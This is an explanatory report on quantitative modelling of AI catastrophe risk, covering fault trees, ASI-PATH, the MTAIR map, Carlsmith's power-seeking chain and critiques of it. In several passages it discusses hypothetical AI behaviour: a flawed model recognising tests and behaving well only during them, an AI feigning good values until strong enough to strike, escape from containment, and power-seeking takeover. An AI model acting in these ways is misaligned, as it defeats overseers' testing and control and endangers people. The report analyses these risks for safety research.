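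Decision trees become large because they repeat the node for an event everywhere the event could occur. In the train-or-wait example, the node for catastrophe appears three times: after training now, after a delay in which the rival overtakes, and after a delay in which it doesn't. An influence diagram of the same problem has one node for catastrophe, with arrows running to it from the decision and from the node for the rival. A table attached to that node holds the same three probabilities, and the expected utilities are the same. If the developer adds three yes-or-no events that could follow any of the pathways, the tree grows from 6 pathways to 48, while the diagram gains three nodes.

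The number of probabilities someone must supply grows just as fast. The table below gives this number for a single option, assuming each event depends on the two before it.

| Yes-or-no events | End points of the tree | Probabilities in the tree | Probabilities in the influence diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 15 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,023 | 35 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,575 | 75 |

An event with two arrows running into it needs four probabilities, one for each combination of outcomes of the two earlier events, so each extra event of this kind adds only four numbers. The total stays small only because the analyst leaves out arrows, each time assuming that one event makes no direct difference to another. If every event depended directly on all the earlier ones, a diagram with 20 events would need 1,048,575 probabilities.

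One advantage of trees over influence diagrams is that they can leave an event out of the branches where it doesn't matter. The rival's overtaking matters only if the developer delays, so the tree has no node for it on the "train now" side. The influence diagram has a node for the rival whatever the developer does, so someone has to fill in a dummy value for the "train now" case. A big model can also be hard to use even when its diagram is compact. Jackson and colleagues note that Bayesian networks, on which influence diagrams build, still run into limits of scale because the computation becomes heavy and experts find it hard to supply well-calibrated numbers for so many nodes.

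### The arithmetic of a fault tree

Barrett and Baum built their model mainly as a fault tree, and its gates follow simple rules, which Shachter and Bertrand (1987), in *Efficient Inference on Generalized Fault Diagrams*, set out:

- AND: multiply the probabilities of the causes.
- OR: multiply the probabilities that each cause does not happen, and subtract the result from 1.
- NOT: subtract the probability from 1.

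Take an invented case. A developer fears that a model with a dangerous hidden flaw will get out into the world. This requires a flaw (probability 0.2) AND a way out. The way out is theft (0.02) OR a mistaken release, and a mistaken release requires that the company's tests miss the flaw (0.1) AND that an outside auditor's tests miss it (0.1). Working up from the bottom:

- Mistaken release: 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01
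- Either way out: 1 − (0.99 × 0.98) = 0.030
- Flawed model gets out: 0.2 × 0.030 = 0.006

So the risk is 0.6%, and theft is twice as likely a way out as a mistaken release.

Even without numbers, the tree shows the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of causes sufficient to produce the top event. One set is a flaw and a theft, and the other is a flaw and two failed tests. Removing one cause from each set would prevent the accident, and only the flaw appears in both.

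The arithmetic assumes that the causes are independent, and here they may well not be. Suppose that in 5% of cases a flawed model recognises tests and behaves well during them, so that both the company and the auditor miss the flaw. In the remaining cases each misses it 5.3% of the time, independently. Each set of tests, taken alone, still misses the flaw 10% of the time, exactly as before. But the chance that both miss it is now

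0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.053² = 0.053,

which is five times the earlier figure. The risk at the top of the tree rises from 0.6% to 1.4%, and a mistaken release is now likelier than a theft. The shared cause also changes what the developer should buy. With independent tests, a third set of the same quality would cut the chance of a mistaken release from 1% to 0.1%. With the shared cause, it would cut it from 5.3% to 5.0%.

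Under an OR gate, assuming independence makes the estimated probability too high rather than too low. The chance that at least one of the two sets of tests misses the flaw is 19% if they are independent, but only about 15% with the shared cause. An analyst who overlooks shared causes will therefore overestimate both the strength of layered defences and the risk from long lists of alternative dangers.

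Shachter and Bertrand addressed this with a hybrid they called a fault influence diagram. It keeps the logic gates but allows causes to depend on one another and one component to feed into several systems. To solve it, one picks a shared cause, works through the diagram once assuming the cause occurs and once assuming it doesn't, and averages the two results, as in the calculation above. Each additional shared cause can double the number of cases, so most of their paper describes a procedure for finding the few causes that need this treatment.

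### ASI-PATH: six conditions for a catastrophe

Barrett and Baum's model, ASI-PATH (short for artificial superintelligence pathways), covers one kind of scenario, in which people build a "seed" AI that can improve its own software or hardware. This leads to a series of ever more capable successors, ending in a superintelligence with enough power to dominate the world, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage.

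The top event has two parts joined by AND: a superintelligence gains that advantage, and its actions are unsafe. Each part needs three conditions. For the advantage:

- superintelligence through self-improvement is possible;
- people create a seed AI;
- containment fails.

For the unsafe actions:

- human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail;
- the AI does not make its own goals safe;
- nothing deters the AI from acting on them.

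Since AND joins all six conditions, preventing any one of them prevents the catastrophe, but some may be hard to prevent because they can come about in many ways. A seed AI, for instance, might have a novel design or be a whole brain emulation. A novel design might be an AI with general intelligence at about the human level, a specialist in AI research that is weaker than people at most other things, or a partial imitation of the brain. Brain emulation, which Muehlhauser treated as a rival to AI in a race to come first, is one of the causes of catastrophe in this model. It needs three steps in turn: scanning a brain, translating the scan into a digital model, and running it.

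Barrett and Baum added catch-all branches at almost every level, such as "other seed AI", "other novel design" and "other failure". These keep the lists formally complete and cause no problems while the model has no numbers. Anyone who quantifies the model will have to estimate the probability of each catch-all branch, and people tend to underestimate such probabilities.

#### Doubt about the gates themselves

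Barrett and Baum were unsure about some of the logic in their fault tree, as well as the probabilities. To describe how attempts to make an AI's goals safe might fail, they distinguished measures that developers build in before launch from measures they take during takeoff. The early measures were safe goals, goals that stay stable as the AI changes, openness to further training, and "other". Barrett and Baum didn't know whether developers need all of these or just one, so they marked two gates "AND/OR?".

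Because a fault tree tracks failures, AND is the hopeful reading, on which every measure has to fail before the AI ends up with unsafe goals. On the OR reading, a single failure is enough. To see how much this matters, suppose that each of the four early measures fails half the time, that the measures during takeoff also fail half the time, and that all the failures are independent. The chance of ending up with unsafe goals is then:

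| | Success at either stage is enough | Both stages must succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Any one early measure is enough | 3% | 53% |
| All four early measures are needed | 47% | 97% |

All four cells use the same inputs. Barrett and Baum suggest giving each combination of gates a probability. If the four were equally likely, the average would be 50%, but a developer would learn much more from the table than from the average, because finding out which gate is right would change the result more than any plausible refinement of the inputs. Jackson and colleagues observe that work on catastrophic AI risk usually leaves uncertainty about model structure implicit, in the discussion or in a choice of several scenarios; Barrett and Baum's gates are an early exception.

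A slip elsewhere in the paper shows how easy it is to choose the wrong gate. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if limits on takeoff fail "or" if containment of the finished superintelligence fails. The next sentence says that the AI gains its advantage if it takes off "and" nobody contains the result. They must mean the second, because an AI that takes off but stays contained has no such advantage. If each line of defence independently fails half the time, an AND gate gives a 25% chance of overall failure and an OR gate gives 75%.

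#### Where the interventions attach

ASI-PATH has five decision nodes, and Barrett and Baum tied each of them to particular causes:

- Review boards, which could stop or defund risky projects, influence each kind of seed AI, and also whether a project goes ahead without any containment.
- Enhancing human abilities influences slow takeoffs, in which people would have time to keep up.
- Confinement, meaning restrictions built into the AI, influences whether it escapes.
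- Enforcement, in which other AI systems hold it back, influences the same thing.
- Encouraging safety research influences the ways in which attempts to make goals safe can fail.

The arrows run to causes near the bottom of the tree because an intervention may work on one cause but not another. For example, a review board might easily spot a large project that imitates the brain but struggle to stop an AI that emerges from existing networks.

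This precision requires many estimates. Barrett and Baum consider three approaches to making an AI's goals safe, including mathematical proof before launch and training the goals during takeoff. Each can fail in five ways: nobody tries it, the theory is wrong, the implementation is wrong, an adversary interferes, or something else happens. Each failure can come before or during takeoff. That makes 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 places where safety research might help, and an analyst would have to estimate its effect at every one.

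Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities because they judged that doing so rigorously would take much more research. They also assigned no costs or utilities to the interventions, so the model can't rank the options even though it has decision nodes.

### A first attempt at numbers

In a companion chapter, *Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development Process*, Barrett and Baum (2017) suggest asking specialists in superintelligence about a model's structure and technology forecasters about its probabilities, since few people are good at both. They also describe the risk as a race to have safety measures in place before superintelligence arrives. Because a fault tree doesn't show when events happen, they sketch an event tree to forecast a breakthrough, with a branch for every year from 2015 to 2100.

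In *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) then assigned trial probabilities to ASI-PATH, using a published dispute between Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. They set the three conditions that the dispute didn't address (possibility, creation of a seed AI, and absence of deterrence) to 1. Neither man supplied the other probabilities, so they based these on their own reading of each man's arguments.

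| Condition | On Bostrom's arguments | On Goertzel's arguments | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| People fail to make the AI's goals safe | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| The AI does not make its own goals safe | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Catastrophe (product) | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

On containment, Bostrom argues that an AI with bad values might behave well until it was strong enough to strike. Goertzel thinks it would give itself away before it learned to deceive anyone. Baum and colleagues gave Goertzel's view 90% of the weight, partly because the AI systems of the time were far from able to deceive people successfully. That argument looks weaker now that developers have reported deceptive behaviour in their own systems. Yet reversing the weights would raise the total probability only from 0.25 to 0.29, because Baum and colleagues assumed that this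 dispute changes the probability of containment failure by just 0.1. The dispute over whether people can give an AI safe goals matters much more, since settling it would move the total to 0.18 or 0.42, depending on who was right.

Baum and colleagues caution that they made the estimates with little effort, that some could be wrong by orders of magnitude, and that both experts could be mistaken. They also think creating a seed AI is far from certain, which would make 0.25 too high. The 0.25 figure averages two positions that rest on different assumptions. The companion chapter warns against this kind of averaging because it hides what the experts disagree about.

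The most useful result from Baum and colleagues is that confinement may have a drawback that ASI-PATH leaves out. In ASI-PATH, the arrow from confinement leads only to the AI's escape, so stricter confinement can only help. Baum and colleagues point out that an isolated AI might have less chance to learn human values, which would make unsafe goals more likely. Suppose strict confinement cut the chance of containment failure from 0.51 to 0.40 but raised the chance of unsafe goals from 0.55 to 0.70. The product of the two would stay at about 0.28, so the risk would not fall. On this analysis, Bostrom, who favours strict isolation, and Goertzel, who favours openness, have each concentrated on a different one of the two effects. Barrett and Baum had said that they drew only some of the possible arrows, but a reader who took the diagram as complete would have misjudged the effect of confinement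 whatever probabilities went into it.

### The MTAIR map

While ASI-PATH describes one scenario, Clarke, Cottier, Englander and colleagues (2022) set out in *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* to map the disputes behind many scenarios. The project began publishing in 2021 and built on Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah's 2019 diagram of "cruxes", the disagreements that people's views of AI risk depend on.

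The map consists of modules, each containing a smaller diagram. Some cover general evidence, such as trends in the cost of computing and possible lessons from human evolution about machine intelligence. These feed into modules on how people might reach "high-level machine intelligence" (roughly, AI able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people do), how suddenly its abilities might grow, and whether training could produce a system with aims its developers didn't intend. Other modules cover lines of safety research and how they could fail.

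For example, people disagree about whether such an AI would act as an agent. The answer affects whether it would try to modify itself or design successors. People also disagree about whether it could succeed. Whether it would try and whether it could succeed both affect how fast its abilities would grow, which affects the chance of catastrophe.

The model ends in two kinds of catastrophe. In one, a single AI system or a coalition gains a decisive strategic advantage, much as in ASI-PATH. In the other, people lose control gradually and nobody seizes power. ASI-PATH can't represent the second kind because its top event requires a superintelligence with a decisive advantage. A catch-all branch lower in the tree can't make up for a top event that is too narrow.

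The arrows also have a looser meaning than the links in a fault tree because, as in any Bayesian network, they need not represent causes. This lets the map include arguments by analogy, which are a large part of the debate, but it limits the map's use in decision-making. Only some of the arrows are causal, and an analyst has to know which ones to work out what an intervention would achieve. For example, a falling barometer is evidence of a storm, but changing its reading would not prevent the storm.

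The team built the map in Analytica, a program for influence diagrams that Muehlhauser had suggested in 2012. Analytica users can assign a probability distribution to each node and run Monte Carlo simulations through the whole network. *Could humans lose control over advanced AI?*, a case study by the software's maker, describes a decision node at the top of the map for what kind of research to fund. With probabilities and values filled in, the map could in principle have been used to compare research programmes.

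The team never got that far with the whole map. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, the eighth post in the project's series, explains that experts would first have to agree on what the questions meant. Asking when high-level machine intelligence will arrive is of little use if respondents define it differently or reject the concept. Some terms were familiar only to people already worried about AI, so most responses to a survey that used them would come from those people.

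The team therefore started with a card-sorting exercise borrowed from anthropology. Participants grouped cards bearing AI safety terms and explained their reasons, so that the team could see how each person divided up the subject. At the time of the post, the team had tried this only on itself and had not worked out how to summarise the results. It also planned to add nodes for doubts about the whole exercise, such as how reliable long-range forecasts are and whether the map had the right structure. These nodes would have lowered confidence in any number the model produced. The team also suggested that the map might be more useful than the estimates.

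The June 2022 summary report describes an "initial" software version that can accept probabilities. When project members produced a quantified model, *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, they set aside most of the map and started from a much shorter argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which needs only six probabilities.

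## Multiplying probabilities along a pathway to catastrophe

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the probability of one pathway to catastrophe by multiplying six numbers. The calculation uses the chain rule of probability:

P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(Aₙ | A₁, …, Aₙ₋₁).

The probability that every step on a pathway happens is the probability of the first step, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on. This rule is exact whether or not the steps are independent. An AND gate that multiplies the unconditional probabilities of its causes is the special case in which earlier steps don't change the probability of later ones.

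Multiplying the probabilities of several steps can give a badly wrong answer if each probability is not conditional on the earlier steps having happened. Suppose the sweets in a jar are all red, all green or all blue, and each colour is equally likely. The chance of drawing six red sweets is 1/3, because if the first is red, the other five must be red too. Multiplying the unconditional 1/3 chance for each of the six sweets would instead give 1 in 729.

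### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's argument concerns what he calls APS systems (advanced, planning and strategically aware). These AI systems outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what power over people would let them do. Carlsmith worries that a system whose aims differ from those its developers intended would seek power to achieve its own aims.

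| Premise, by 2070 | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become possible and affordable to build | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| 3. Building ones that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion in damage | 0.65 | 0.14 |
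| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 0.40 | 0.054 |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.051 |

An existential catastrophe here means an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity, so it need not kill everyone.

Carlsmith expected developers to find it very hard to build a system that would never seek power improperly, but he gave the third premise only 40%. He reasoned that a system might behave well in the situations it actually encountered, and that ordinary testing should expose many problems unless the system hides them. He gave the fifth premise 40% because $1 trillion in damage is about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, and a world that had suffered that much could still bring the problem under control.

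Carlsmith did not intend the resulting 5% to be precise. Using low and high estimates for the premises gave products ranging from about 1% to 40%, and the central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on Carlsmith's mood and which considerations came to mind. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10% but gave no new figures for the individual premises.

Companies already compete to build AI agents, so a reader in 2026 might take Carlsmith's first two premises as given. The other four multiply to about 10%. That shouldn't be read as an update of his estimate, because changing one probability in a chain can require changes to later ones. His 40% for the third premise partly reflected the fifty years that researchers might have to solve the problem. If APS systems arrive decades before 2070, researchers will have much less time, and the third premise should probably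 get a higher figure.

The product also covers only one pathway. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines the total probability of an existential outcome as the probability of reaching it through a specified catastrophe plus the probability of reaching it without one, for instance through a gradual and permanent loss of human control. Carlsmith likewise treated 5% as a lower bound, and would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that break one of the premises, such as researchers building an APS system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. Catastrophes from people misusing AI would add further probability.

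### The dispute over long chains

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute that Muehlhauser later ran, thinks that estimates of this kind tend to come out too low. Yudkowsky calls the error the "multiple stage fallacy". The blogger jefftk (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes Yudkowsky's account, which makes three complaints:

- People multiply unconditional probabilities, or try to condition on the earlier steps but don't change their minds enough.
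- They forget that there may be other routes to the same outcome, so that some of the listed steps needn't happen.
- They prefer middling probabilities, so adding steps can drive any estimate towards zero.

Yudkowsky's main example was the statistician Nate Silver's list of six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the 2016 Republican nomination. Someone who imagines Trump surviving the first four stages should also imagine having been wrong about him four times, which is hard to do in advance.

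The preference for middling numbers can by itself make the final estimate far too low. If a claim with a true probability of 90% is split into twelve equally likely steps, each step should get about 99.1%. A cautious person who never gives a step more than 95% would end up with at most 54% for the whole claim.

Yudkowsky later applied the charge to Carlsmith in a comment on the post *epistemic advantages of working as a moderate*, mocking the 5% estimate for including only an 80% chance that anyone would try to build agentic AI. Other readers pointed out that the second premise is about strong incentives to build APS systems, a much narrower category than agentic AI, and Yudkowsky accepted the correction. One of those readers still agreed with the broader charge, because an AI takeover could happen without those incentives.

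Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague, instead thinks that disaster is the default and that avoiding it requires many things to go right. Suppose there are six conditions, each with a probability of 0.6 given that the earlier ones hold. The probability of catastrophe is 0.6⁶, or 4.7%, if catastrophe requires all six, but 95.3% if survival does.

The disagreement is largely about whether catastrophe or survival requires many conditions to be met. Soares points to the number of organisations working on advanced AI, any one of which might cause the catastrophe. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker where Carlsmith wrote the report, thinks humanity could survive without meeting any particular set of conditions. If so, requiring a complete plan would make survival look less likely than it is, since people have seldom had one for earlier dangers.

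Lists of routes to disaster can mislead too. *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, as the title of one forum post puts it. Someone who gives a modest probability to each of ten routes and adds them up can reach an alarming total, just as someone who multiplies ten middling steps can reach a reassuring one. (Models that start from stories of how humanity survives face the same difficulty in reverse.)

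Carlsmith anticipated much of the criticism, arguing that some events really do require many steps, and that a short argument, or a single guess at the conclusion, can make it easy to overlook how many things have to be true. Carlsmith also tried a version with three premises: a 65% chance that APS systems are feasible, a 35% chance that safe ones are much harder to build, and a 20% chance that unsafe ones then cause an existential catastrophe. The product is again about 5%. This is only weak evidence that the number of steps didn't drive the result, because Carlsmith already knew the original answer and was trying to keep the figures consistent.

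The chain leaves out routes to catastrophe in which one of its premises is false. Carlsmith said that learning a premise was false would make the danger seem much smaller, at least for the next half-century, and anyone who agrees should expect the omitted routes to add little to the total risk. The chain is unsuitable for people who think takeover could easily happen without, say, the third or fourth premise.

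Yudkowsky had called the blogger jefftk's estimate of whether cryonics would work an "egregious" example of the fallacy. (Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them.) jefftk replied that every number in the estimate was conditional on the earlier steps, and that the alternative routes to revival were far less likely than the main one. But jefftk conceded that an early version had so many categories of "other" failure that together they came to 75%.

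More generally, jefftk defended the method by pointing to businesses, which routinely multiply the rates at which customers get through each stage of a purchase to estimate how many will complete it. That works well, but businesses can measure those rates, while nobody can measure how often $1 trillion of AI damage leads to the end of human control. The evidence that long chains usually mislead is also thin. Yudkowsky had offered only two examples, as jefftk noted.

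### Two experts and six steps

The failure to condition is easiest to see when experts disagree. Suppose a worried expert gives each of six steps a probability of 0.9, and a relaxed expert gives each one 0.3. An analyst who trusts them equally could combine their answers in two ways:

- Average the experts at each step, then multiply: 0.6⁶ = 0.047.
- Multiply each expert's steps, then average: (0.9⁶ + 0.3⁶) / 2 = (0.531 + 0.001) / 2 = 0.266.

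The correct answer is 0.266 if the analyst thinks that one of the two experts is right about every step, and that each expert is equally likely to be the right one. The chain rule gives the same answer, provided that the analyst updates each expert's probability of being right after every step.

| Step | Chance that the worried expert is right, given the earlier steps | Probability of this step, given the earlier steps |
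|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| 6 | 0.996 | 0.90 |

The probabilities in the right-hand column multiply to 0.266. Each step that happens is evidence for the worried expert, who thought it three times as likely as the relaxed expert did. By the sixth step, the analyst should give the relaxed expert almost no weight. Using 0.6 at every step ignores the evidence from the first five, which is Yudkowsky's first complaint.

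The lower figure, 0.047, would be correct if the experts' errors were unrelated from one step to the next. In that case, the worried expert might be right about engineering and the relaxed expert right about politics, so the analyst should weigh their estimates separately at each step. Real disagreements probably fall between the two extremes. Open Philanthropy asked several reviewers for their own figures on Carlsmith's premises, and those who expected safe systems to be hard to build also tended to expect a takeover to succeed. The sample was tiny, but general optimism or pessimism would produce that pattern. Anyone who combines experts' estimates for the stages of a cyberattack has to make the same choice.

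A third method takes the geometric mean of the experts' odds, where the odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. The worried expert's 0.531 becomes odds of about 1.13, and the relaxed expert's product becomes odds of about 0.0007. Multiplying these odds, taking the square root and converting the result back to a probability gives 0.028, which is lower still. Weighting the two experts equally can therefore give an estimate of 27%, 5% or 3%, depending on the method.

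### Froolow's "low-risk worlds"

In 2022 a health economist writing under the name Froolow used this kind of averaging to argue that AI risk was much lower than most people concerned about it believed. Froolow's essay was an entry in a contest in which the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, offered prizes for arguments that would change its estimates of AI risk.

Froolow surveyed 42 readers of three websites where people discuss AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. The questions followed Carlsmith's premises, with two changes. Respondents could assume that someone would eventually build the AI, which removed the 2070 deadline, and a new step excluded cases in which people deliberately told an AI to wipe out humanity.

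Froolow then borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had applied to the question of why nobody has found alien civilisations. A computer picked a respondent's answer at random, separately for each of the six steps, then multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of these synthetic estimates were below 3%, while about 5% were 50% or more. Their geometric mean of odds was 1.6%, which was Froolow's headline figure.

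The result occurs because the product can't be higher than the lowest probability in the chain. If one step is given 0.01, the product is only 0.01 even when every other step is certain. Froolow concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low, but might live in one where it is very high, and that a single average doesn't show this.

Critics had two main objections, one to the mixing of respondents and one to the choice of average. Froolow answered questions about both with calculations that show how much each mattered:

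| How the answers were multiplied | Ordinary average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Steps drawn from different respondents | 9.65% | 1.6% |
| Each respondent's own six answers | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Mixing the respondents' answers cuts the ordinary average almost in half. The choice of average changes the answer far more, by a factor of six or seven. For someone deciding what to do, the ordinary average is the right one if the synthetic estimates represent worlds we might be living in. Froolow's results gave a 7.6% chance of being in a world where the risk exceeded 35%. Those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7 percentage points, to the overall risk, so the total must be higher than 1.6%.

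A geometric mean of odds can be a sensible way to combine forecasts from people with similar information. But Froolow applied it after turning the forecasts into a range of possible worlds, and acknowledged in the discussion that there might be no principled reason to prefer it here. The result was also sensitive to extreme answers. When Froolow dropped the highest and lowest 10% of answers at each step, the headline figure rose to about 7%.

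Froolow's point about the spread holds despite these objections. The owner of a house with a 10% chance of catching fire each year might learn that the chance is 50% if a particular local electrician did the wiring and 1% otherwise. The owner should find out who did the wiring before deciding whether to replace it, which is another example of the value of information. Until then, though, the chance of a fire this year is still 10%, and a fair insurance premium would reflect that.

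In Froolow's survey, the question most worth settling was whether people could stop an AI system that had begun to seek power. Self-described experts gave a 3 in 4 chance that people couldn't, while other respondents gave about a 1 in 2 chance. This step accounted for almost all of the difference between the two groups' overall estimates.

### The Analytica model

The MTAIR project's quantified model, which Martin, Chrisman and Englander published in 2023, lets users explore these disagreements by moving six sliders to set probabilities for Carlsmith's premises. Users can compare the result with the figures from Carlsmith and the Open Philanthropy reviewers. The reviewers' median estimate of the risk was 9.15%, but their estimates differed very widely. A few reviewers have no result because they were reluctant to accept how Carlsmith divided up the question.

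The model adds what its makers call meta-uncertainty, a probability distribution over the probabilities. For each premise, it fits a smooth curve to the reviewers' answers. It then repeatedly draws one probability from each of the six curves and multiplies them together. In one run, half of the products fell below 1% and a tenth exceeded 15%. The median is so far below the reviewers' 9.15% probably in part because the model draws each probability independently, which ignores that some reviewers gave high probabilities for every premise and others gave low ones.

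Adding meta-uncertainty to Carlsmith's own figures lowers the median from 5% to about 0.75%. It would be odd if knowing less about AI made the world safer, and Martin, Chrisman and Englander show that it doesn't. Take two steps, each equally likely to have a true probability of 0.2 or 0.8. The four possible products are 0.04, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.64. Their median is 0.16, but their average is 0.25, the same as if both steps had a probability of exactly 0.5. In symbols,

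E[xy] = E[x] × E[y] + cov(x, y),

where E is the average and cov, the covariance, measures how far x and y rise and fall together. It is zero when they are independent, so greater uncertainty then leaves the average alone. If x and y rise together, the covariance is positive and the average product goes up. Reversing the question exposes the illusion: if survival required the two steps, the same uncertainty would lower the median chance of survival and make the world look more dangerous.

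In the original problem about aliens, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord wanted the probability that there are no other civilisations within reach. That depends on how often the product is very small, which can't be worked out from the average number of civilisations. The probability of an AI catastrophe, by contrast, is itself an average over the possibilities, so the method that helped with aliens is misleading here.

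The model also includes what forecasters call an outside view, meaning a judgment based on how similar claims have fared rather than on the details of this one. Users consider five comparisons:

- what happened when a more intelligent species appeared;
- how past predictions of human extinction turned out;
- whether this century is likely to be the most important in history;
- how accurate long-range forecasts have been;
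- how often people have correctly predicted that a technology would transform society.

Users then decide how much weight to give these considerations against Carlsmith's chain. If the chain gives 5%, the outside view gives 1%, and the user gives the chain three times as much weight, the combined estimate is 4%. Choosing the weights is a matter of judgment, and because the comparisons overlap, a sceptic could easily count one doubt about long-range forecasting several times.

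At a workshop on the model, participants had trouble with the premises themselves. The $1 trillion step fitted some scenarios badly, because an AI system might take over quietly, by persuasion or by acquiring resources legally, without first doing obvious damage. It was also unclear whether money spent on defence should count towards the $1 trillion.

The third premise caused a subtler problem, because a careful developer might build a safe system before a reckless rival deploys a dangerous one, even if safe systems are much harder to build. To estimate the fourth premise, people therefore have to average over worlds with and without safe AI defenders, and with ample warning or none. The chain rule requires this, but few people can do it reliably in their heads. Participants suggested splitting the third premise into the difficulty of building safe systems and the likelihood that someone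 builds unsafe ones. That would make each question clearer but lengthen the chain.

### A map of the doom debate

In 2026 a team led by Sean Herrington at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, published an online tree that adds up several pathways instead of following just one. A user chooses the danger (extinction, for instance, or the use of a bioweapon) and a time limit, then assigns probabilities at four successive divisions:

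- AI makes the danger more likely, or it doesn't.
- Most of the added danger comes from a single AI system, or from several.
- That single system has an internal model of the danger it creates, or it lacks one.
- If it has such a model, it expects the disaster, or it causes the disaster by mistake.

The branches at each split are meant to cover every possibility without overlapping, so the user can add their probabilities of catastrophe to get the total. Below the top of the tree, each box shows two probabilities. Suppose there is a 60% chance that AI makes catastrophe more likely, a 50% chance in that case that a single system dominates, and a 20% chance that such a system causes a catastrophe. The main number in the "single system" box is the probability that all three happen, 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 6%. The number beneath it is the same probability given that AI makes catastrophe more likely,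 0.5 × 0.2 = 10%.

To complete the example, suppose that worlds with several important AI systems have a 10% chance of catastrophe, and that worlds where AI doesn't add to the danger have a 1% chance. The total is

0.6 × (0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.10) + 0.4 × 0.01 = 9.4%.

The site measures sensitivity as the derivative of this total with respect to each input, which is roughly how far the total moves per small change in that input. Raising the chance of catastrophe under a single dominant system by one percentage point raises the total by 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 points. Raising the chance that a single system dominates by one point adds only 0.6 × (0.20 − 0.10) = 0.06 points, because the alternative is also dangerous. In a simple chain, the derivative for a step is the whole product divided by that step's probability, so the total is most sensitive to the least likely steps. Raising the probability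 of Carlsmith's third or fifth premise by one point adds about 0.13 points to the total, compared with 0.05 for the sixth.

An input can have a large derivative without being uncertain, so users can also enter ranges, and the site estimates how much narrowing each range would reduce the uncertainty in the total. Another tool compares two people by replacing one person's answer to a single question with the other's. This can push their totals further apart. If a pessimist is more hopeful than an optimist about one branch, adopting the optimist's figure for that branch makes the pessimist's total even more pessimistic.

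Herrington's team wanted a structure that people with very different views could accept. They reported that drawing the tree made them more concerned that a powerful, well-intentioned AI system could make a mistake. Some early readers thought the tree was built around the wrong questions. They doubted that an AI system's expectations about the disaster mattered much, and wanted questions about how fast AI would improve and whether present safety methods would keep working. One reader's estimate depended mainly on how hard alignment is and whether governments would agree to a strong treaty restricting AI, but the tree has no separate branch for either.

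## Quantified models of AI misuse

Carlsmith's chain and ASI-PATH concern AI systems that seize power for themselves. More data is available for estimating the risk of people using AI to do harm. Criminals already attack computer networks, victims report some of the damage, and developers test their AI models on hacking exercises. In 2025 and 2026, several groups used this kind of evidence to build quantitative risk models, mostly for cyberattacks, where the records are best.

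*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) notes that before that, researchers often wrote scenarios and estimated quantities separately. Large developers relied on capability thresholds, adding safeguards once a model did well enough on a dangerous task. Such a threshold doesn't show how much harm to expect or how much of it the safeguards would prevent.

### Four factors

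Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a six-step method developed at the nonprofit SaferAI. (Their Barrett is not the Barrett of ASI-PATH.) For misuse, it calculates

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

The calculation is done once without AI and once with it. These numbers are invented:

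| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 130 | 1.30 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 20 | 25 | 1.25 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 6% | 1.20 |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $220,000 | 1.10 |
| Expected yearly harm | $20 million | $42.9 million | 2.1 |

The harm more than doubles even though no factor rises by more than 30%. Someone who looked only at whether AI makes an attack more likely to succeed would count the 1.20 multiplier but miss the other increases.

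The analyst first chooses scenarios. Combining standard lists of attackers, targets and types of attack gives 560 possibilities, so Murray and colleagues keep mainly those that are plausible, have happened before, and in which AI seems likely to help.

Next, the analyst breaks each scenario into the steps an attacker must complete, joined by AND and OR gates as in a fault tree. A CHOICE gate is used where the attacker can try only one of several alternatives. Small steps are easier to estimate and show where a defender could stop the attack. But the breakdown can leave out routes that an expert would have allowed for when judging the attack as a whole. Experts may also picture different routes, so that their combined answers don't describe any attack that could happen.

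The third step is to estimate the risk without AI, using past incidents and expert review. To check that reviewers were paying attention, the team falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one of them, and he objected to all three. This suggests that he was paying attention, but the team tested only one reviewer.

### From a benchmark score to a risk

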